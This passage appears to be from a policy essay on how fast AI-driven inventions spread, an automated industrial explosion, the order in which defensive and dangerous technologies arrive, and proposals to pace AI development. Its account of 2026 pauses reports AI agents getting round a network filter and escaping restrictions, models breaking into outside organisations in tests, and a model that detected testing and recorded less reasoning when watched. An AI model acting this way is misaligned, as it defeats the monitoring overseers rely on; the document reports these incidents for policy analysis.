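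Some of those limits are deliberate, and governments can adjust them to speed up adoption as well as slow it down. Small drones spread quickly in the United States after the aviation regulator set clear rules for them in 2016. Other delays are unintended, so a long gap between invention and use doesn't prove that anyone is controlling it. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious.

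Narayanan has kept to this view as AI has improved. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he still expected the main effects to take decades.

### What the adoption figures measure

Progress at one stage is weak evidence of progress at the next. In slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan warns that testing a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think this reveals very little about whether it could practise law, because the exam mostly rewards recalling and applying memorised information. Trials in which professionals use AI in realistic work are a better test. When they wrote in 2025, such trials generally showed a modest benefit.

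A large gain in output can lead to a smaller gain in what reaches users. Suppose AI lets programmers write three times as much code, but they release only 1.5 times as many programs. Each release then takes twice as much code as before, on average. Some of the extra code may have made the programs better. But somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and find users for it.

A survey that only counts users does not distinguish a firm that writes the odd email with a chatbot from one that has reorganised itself around AI. In August 2024, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study also found that generative AI reached 40% adoption within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached only 20% in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers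 cost far more to try, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each technology. They think a different measure might show that AI has spread more slowly than computers did.

Profits are also an imperfect measure, because they depend on who gains from AI as well as on how useful it is. If every company in an industry cuts its costs by 10% and competition forces them to lower their prices, customers gain and profits stay the same.

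The small share of working hours fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people take time to change how they work. But even good figures on the use of AI would be a poor guide to how quickly people would adopt the technologies that AI might invent. Companies have to reorganize their work to get much out of a general tool like AI, while a patient only needs an injection to benefit from a vaccine. Health workers gave billions of doses of COVID vaccine within about a year of the first approvals.

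Surveys also describe typical users, whereas the danger from a weapon depends on the first person willing to use it. If only 1% of the world's laboratories had adopted a tool for designing pathogens, that would count as very slow diffusion, but the danger would still be serious if one of them were planning an attack.

### Robots that build robots

The industrial explosion is the strongest reason to expect a much shorter production stage. Today there is little point in doubling the number of factories, because nobody can double the number of workers to run them. If AI could control robots well enough to do factory work, the robots from one factory could staff the next. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, as long as raw materials don't run short.

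Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* how quickly an industrial economy could copy itself if machines did all the work. He uses US government tables that record what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. He finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

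That is far faster than any economy grows today, mainly because people consume about four fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. An automated economy could put nearly everything into growth. If it reinvested only half, output would still double every 20 months. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate much. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour recoups its price after 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

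Suppose people want a billion of the virus-killing lamps and existing factories make 20 million a year. Without new factories, making them would take 50 years. If output doubles every year, it would take about five.

But annual doubling applies to an economy that is already automated. Binder expects total production to take several years to double starting from today's economy. Electricity generation would double in about four years and double again two years later. If lamp production doubled only every four years, the billionth lamp would come after 13 years. In the meantime, investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise. That could be bad timing for protective equipment, because in the first years after AI takes over research, inventions could come very quickly while factory space was scarcer and more expensive than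 it is now.

Chips show the same difference in speed. According to Forethought, training a leading AI model takes about three months, getting a new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years, though AI might shorten all of these times.

Binder accepts that diffusion will delay the explosion, but only by a few years. He compares AI systems to newly arrived skilled workers, whom an employer can tell what to do, so he doesn't expect them to spread as slowly as cars or trains did. Narayanan and Kapoor are much less optimistic, because much of the knowledge within a company isn't written down, and AI might have to learn it separately in each one. Their objection is a good one for existing hospitals and banks but weaker for new factories, whose owners can design them around robots from the start. Binder also argues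 that even if robots couldn't do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could support a 20-fold rise in production, which is more than four doublings.

Binder's estimate is about making things, and he says that whether AI can replace doctors doesn't affect the growth rate. But it greatly affects how soon a new medicine reaches patients. Robots could fill a warehouse with vaccine in a week without shortening the approval stage.

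The industrial explosion would also make it harder to restrain a technology at the production stage. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, their owners would build in another, and that a country that refused them would fall behind those that didn't. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a summary of an interview with him, therefore describes restraint as unstable. Countries with strong industry and permissive rules, possibly including China and the Gulf states, might play a larger part in such an explosion than in one that needed only better software. Export bans or factory inspections would then work only if these countries took part.

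### Who needs permission

Most of the evidence for slow diffusion comes from places with regulators, paying customers and courts. A hospital waits for proof that a tool is safe because a mistake could kill patients and lead to lawsuits. Someone building a weapon in secret has no such reason to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and pressures of its own, so their case for slow change does not cover some of the technologies whose order matters most.

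Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear technology to argue that countries will not compete to be careless with civilian AI. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but never raced in the same way to build nuclear power stations. Accidents at power stations hurt people nearby, and the public backlash held the industry back in many countries. But the example also shows that the gap between invention and use can delay the useful form of a technology much more than the dangerous one.

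A medicine can take longer to reach use than a weapon partly because many people have to agree to its use, while a weapon may need only one willing person. If a drug has an 80% chance of getting through each of four stages on schedule, its chance of arriving on time is only 41%. For a dangerous design, the number of people who have it matters most. Suppose each holder has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is about 1% with ten holders and 63% with a thousand. These figures are invented and assume that people act independently, but they illustrate why limiting the number of holders is so useful.

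Governments can also exempt themselves from rules that delay companies. A government that requires years of trials for a new drug can order a new weapon into production immediately. Today it would still need willing workers and soldiers, but Binder expects an automated economy to need no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers.

Attackers still need things from other people, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor would focus most defences against misuse on those needs. They give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. An AI asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on email filters, safer browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would control materials and screen orders, as DNA suppliers do. This is sound advice for any weapon that needs unusual ingredients, but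 it helps much less when an attacker needs only a computer and something sold in every electronics shop.

### A drug and a file

Suppose a laboratory finishes two designs on the same day, a drug for a lung disease and a program that lets cheap drones hunt people in groups. Although neither protects against the other, comparing them shows how much control people have over each. The times below are rough guesses. The middle column assumes that AI has made drugs more effective, so trials can be shorter, and that robots have sped up laboratories and factories.

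| Stage after design | Drug today | Drug with advanced AI and robots | Drone program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype and early tests | 18 months | 9 months | A week of test flights |
| Trials and approval | 6 years | 2 years | None |
| Production | 6 months | 1 month | Minutes, to copy the file |
| Adoption | 2 years | 1 year | A few days, for someone who owns the drones |
| Total | 10 years | 3 years 10 months | Less than two weeks |

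AI and robots cut the time needed to bring the drug into use by more than six years, but they can save almost no time on the program. Even so, the program comes into use more than three and a half years before the drug. A regulator could shorten the wait for the drug by approving it after one year of trials and monitoring patients afterwards, but it would still be almost three years away.

Somebody would have to keep the program secret for nearly four years to bring the drug into use first. The laboratory could do this on its own for a while. But if its nearest rival is two years behind at today's pace and research is going ten times as fast, the rival will have its own version in about ten weeks. If either of them then loses control of a copy, no regulator can recall it. Governments could still restrict new drones or require manufacturers to limit where they fly, but they could do little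 about the millions that people already own.

The drug is easy to stop at almost every stage after design. A regulator can refuse it, a manufacturer can decline to make it, and an insurer can decline to pay for it. These powers are valuable if the drug turns out to be harmful, but nobody can use them to get the drug into use before the program.

### Where people keep control after invention

People have the most control over technologies that need large, rare or conspicuous equipment. Scanning a human brain within a year would take an enormous number of microscopes, and sending probes to other stars would take launch sites that other countries can see. If the few governments that could do these things agreed on an order, they could probably keep to it. A treatment that changed people's preferences would also be fairly easy to hold back if only clinics could provide it, since regulators already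 license clinics.

Once medicines, vaccines and the lamps have been invented, governments can do a lot to delay their use but only a little to speed it up. They can save some time by agreeing on trial rules, ordering in advance and paying for factories before they know exactly which product they will need.

Some weapons do serious harm only in large numbers. An automated army would need factories and a lot of electricity, and inspectors could look for both. The buildup would give rivals some time to object or agree on limits, but an industrial explosion would shorten it. Binder points out that when output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

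People have very little control over software, algorithms and trained AI models once copies are in circulation, so the important choice comes earlier, when they decide what to research or who gets access. Pathogens are partly like this, since anyone can copy a genetic sequence, but an attacker still has to obtain the DNA and do the laboratory work.

Atomically precise manufacturing could be easy to control at first and very hard to control later. The first protein machines would need specialised laboratories and skilled suppliers, and a government could license both. A general assembler of the kind Bostrom feared could make copies of itself from ordinary chemicals, so anyone who wanted to control its production would have to do so before somebody built the first one.

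## Slowing AI as a way of spacing out what follows

People have little control over a drone program or a general assembler once copies exist, so it may be better to gain time before anyone invents them. Slowing AI itself is the broadest way to do that. This can change when AI takes over most research, how fast progress is after that, or the order in which new technologies arrive.

### Start, pace and order

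In the earlier example, a vaccine platform is ten years away at today's pace and cheap pathogen design is 15 years away. The table counts time from the date when AI would take over research if nobody intervened.

| Policy | Vaccine platform arrives | Pathogen design arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and both fields run ten times as fast | 1 year | 1 year 6 months | 6 months |
| AI takes over research three years later | 3 years 8 months | 4 years 2 months | 6 months |
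| Both fields run only 2.5 times as fast | 4 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| Pathogen research alone slows, to five times | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years |

A later start gives people three more years to prepare but leaves the gap at six months. A slower pace stretches the gap to two years, which is just enough if vaccines need two years to come into wide use. Neither policy changes which technology comes first. Changing the order would require selectively steering research so that one field speeds up or slows down relative to the other.

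Slowing AI helps most with protections that AI can't speed up. If air filters spread only as owners replace old ventilation systems, 7.5% of buildings will have them after 18 months and 30% after six years.

Slowing AI would slow some fields more than others. AI speeds up genome design far more than it speeds up fitting filters, so weaker AI would delay genome design more. That could shift the order slightly in favour of physical protections, but slowing AI would also delay protections that depend on it, such as software that finds security flaws.

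### Three routes to a slower intelligence explosion

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests three ways to slow AI development. One is for a leading power, such as the United States with its allies, to build a large lead and then go slowly through the most dangerous period. If its nearest rival is 12 months behind, the leader can stop completely for a year, or run at half speed for two, before the rival catches up. With a four-month lead, it can run at half speed for only eight months.

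MacAskill and Moorhouse think an agreement could preserve a country's lead if that country credibly promises to share power and benefits with those behind. But a country has to race to get a large lead, and racing may bring the intelligence explosion sooner. The country may also be unwilling to slow down once it is winning.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that American restrictions would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. If this slowed China to three-quarters speed while the United States ran at half speed, a 12-month lead would last four years instead of two. The effect would probably fade as Chinese companies caught up, because they would have less left to copy.

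Another way to slow AI progress is to adopt safety rules that are worth having anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of compulsory tests for alignment and dangerous capabilities before a model's release. Such tests would slow AI most when it is moving fastest. If a company takes 12 months to develop each generation of models, a two-month test makes the cycle a sixth longer. If AI researchers have cut development to one month, the same test makes the cycle three times as long.

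This works only if the company has to wait for the result before using the model to build the next one. A rule about public release wouldn't require that wait, and an intelligence explosion could happen almost entirely inside a company. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that such rules would probably need international agreement, since otherwise they could help the countries that ignore them.

Their third route is to start the intelligence explosion earlier so that it peaks lower. The feedback loop in AI software runs until a shortage of computing power stops it. If people find more of the possible improvements beforehand, fewer remain for AI to find very quickly.

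Suppose software can become 10,000 times as efficient before computing power limits it. On the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so progress at the end would be about 36 times as fast as at the start. If people had made software a hundred times as efficient before AI took over the work, only another hundredfold gain would remain, and progress would peak at about six times its starting speed.

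An earlier start would also mean fewer chips. Computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so starting two years sooner would leave about a sixth as much. Starting earlier would also give people more time to benefit from excellent AI advice before the hardest challenges arrived.

One objection to starting earlier is that people would have less time to prepare. The new American policy on DNA screening will take full effect 29 months after the original order, and starting two years earlier would remove 24 of those months. Rivals would also have less time to reach agreements that they would sign only while neither is ahead.

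Nobody knows how much more efficient software can become. If it could become a hundred million times as efficient, making the first hundredfold improvement early would lower the peak from about 1,300 times the starting speed to about 220 times, which is still too fast for legislatures to keep up with. AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to improve their algorithms quickly, so governments could add little by encouraging this, and doing so would give companies a convenient excuse for racing.

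### What governments could prepare

Chan and colleagues think governments should prepare their measures in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. The first priority is to find out how far companies have automated AI research. Companies use new systems internally before releasing them, so outsiders could miss the start of an intelligence explosion.

Companies would report how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research. These figures would help economists estimate whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. Companies would also report what share of research contributions comes from AI, how quickly algorithms are improving, and any incidents involving internal systems. Governments could go further and require independent testing before a company uses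 a system internally, or place auditors inside the company, much as American nuclear power stations already have resident inspectors.

The second priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. Governments could let a company continue developing AI only if it has adequate safeguards, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Suppose AI can complete week-long tasks, and the length of task it can complete doubles every three months. It would reach six-month tasks in about 14 months. If the law allowed only one doubling a year, that would take almost five years.

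To enforce a limit like this, governments would need tools to check compliance, closer oversight of data centres and a way to pause particular research jobs. Chan and colleagues also suggest keeping some automated research systems on networks with no outside connection. To make war less likely, countries could share incident reports and say whether they would try to deter another country from scaling up automated AI research.

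The last priority is to prepare for an intelligence explosion that happens anyway. Governments could use AI to respond faster and keep emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. They could also fund medical defences against AI-enabled biological attacks, and give citizens access to AI tools for detecting unlawful uses of AI, including by the government. These measures would put protection in place faster, so they would be useful even if nobody managed to slow AI down.

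### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed its own work twice in 2026, both times after its systems had escaped their restrictions. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, citing the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*, while smaller runs continued.

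The stricter security caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the secured systems, which let protective research restart before some of the other work. This is a small-scale example of sequencing.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Chinese news site 千龙网, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, but ChatGPT and its service for software developers kept running. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

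During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted systems and found flaws that the company then fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

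Anthropic slowed some of its work too, after its models broke into outside organisations during security tests. 千龙网 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a several-week pause in higher-risk reinforcement learning.

These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop and restart its most advanced training, but much weaker evidence that anyone can slow the whole field. An 11-day pause at one company delays later technologies by 11 days at most, and by less if other companies keep working. Even within OpenAI, the August restrictions on Astra mostly shifted computing power to other models.

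### Plans for a common pace

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down later and did not call for an immediate slowdown. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, commented that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

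Amodei published his own call in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace within the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this.

In a second essay, Amodei listed five elements he thinks any effective AI law should contain. In his early December review, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while staying near the front of the race. Other companies may copy its safety practices, but its speed also encourages them to race.

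Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from pausing. He thinks it would be a blunder to stop AI progress and later resume it from a worse position. Pacing means adjusting the speed to what security and institutions can handle, but he says nobody knows how to do this in practice. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that in October Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. It expects agreement among the leading developers to be difficult.

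OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should apply.

Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A limit based on perplexity alone would be easy to get around, because developers can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements made after the main stage of training are equivalent to a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

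Tests of behaviour are less reliable if the model can detect them. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers said they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later built on Pachocki's idea. They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, which developers could raise as safety methods improved. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the two want the first threshold to prioritize monitoring. In October, OpenAI had also promised in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it would soon publish concrete policy proposals on pacing.

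### What the governments agreed

President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. He still opposed broad restrictions in November, The Straits Times reports, but the Democrats had just won control of Congress in the midterms and could press for tougher rules.

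A few days before the accord, the United States and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the November talks in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described their aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

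The warning channel is the most likely result. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two countries to discuss comprehensive rules for AI. One of them, Paul Triolo, said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which of these to share with each other. The reporting rules that Chan and colleagues recommend could meet part of this need.

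None of these steps was meant to set the order in which later technologies arrive. The companies paused to secure their own systems, the accord covers how they supervise themselves, and the dialogue is mainly about accidents and testing. Pachocki's limits would affect the pace if developers adopted them, but would leave open the choice between vaccine research and drone research.

### The case against slowing

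The strongest reason to go faster is medicine. About 60 million people die each year. If AI-led research could eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would lead to six million more deaths, while the catastrophes governments were guarding against might never happen. Chan and colleagues accept that an intelligence explosion could bring cures forward by years or decades. Delay could also make the world less safe by slowing economic growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that richer societies invest more in safety and are less likely to go to war.

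How much people lose from a slowdown depends on what it stops. Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could keep using the ones they have, which she thinks could still transform medicine. Slower AI also matters less when clinical trials take up most of a drug's development time. If a drug needs one month of design and four years of trials, quadrupling the design time delays it by only three months. But better AI might have found a drug that needed shorter trials, so this answers only part of the objection.

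Slowing down may also let less careful rivals take the lead. A company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to go first. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. OpenAI's August slowdown prompted the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, and the company acknowledged that its September pause hurt its competitive position.

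Restrictions on the best models may do little to stop attackers. Nick Mo, who runs a security company, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* that models anyone can download already have similar capabilities. For the order of technologies, losing influence over research might matter more. If a company that would put vaccines before risky research falls behind, a less careful one may set the order instead.

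This is a very good argument against a long slowdown by one company or country. It is weaker against a short slowdown by a leader with time to spare, or against limits that every major developer has to follow. But both are hard to arrange, and neither happened in 2026.

The third objection is that a slowdown would expose people to present dangers for longer. Suppose, for illustration, that these dangers carry a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year. A slowdown that delays advanced AI by ten years would then add almost five percentage points of risk, and it would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from advanced AI's arrival by more than that. Bostrom was willing to wait because he thought the present risk was low, but someone who expects a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic soon should be much less willing.

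A slower pace doesn't change the order in which technologies arrive, so it also lengthens the gap when a danger comes before its defense. If people can already make a dangerous virus, and the vaccine platform needs five more years of progress at today's pace, the wait will be six months if progress is ten times faster and two years if it is 2.5 times faster. Distributing the vaccines will take additional time.

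This objection is particularly serious for biology, where some of the danger has already arrived. It is a reason to slow the AI that automates AI research, as Forethought proposes, while letting narrower tools for vaccines and early detection advance at full speed. Those tools would still lose any help they would have had from more general AI.
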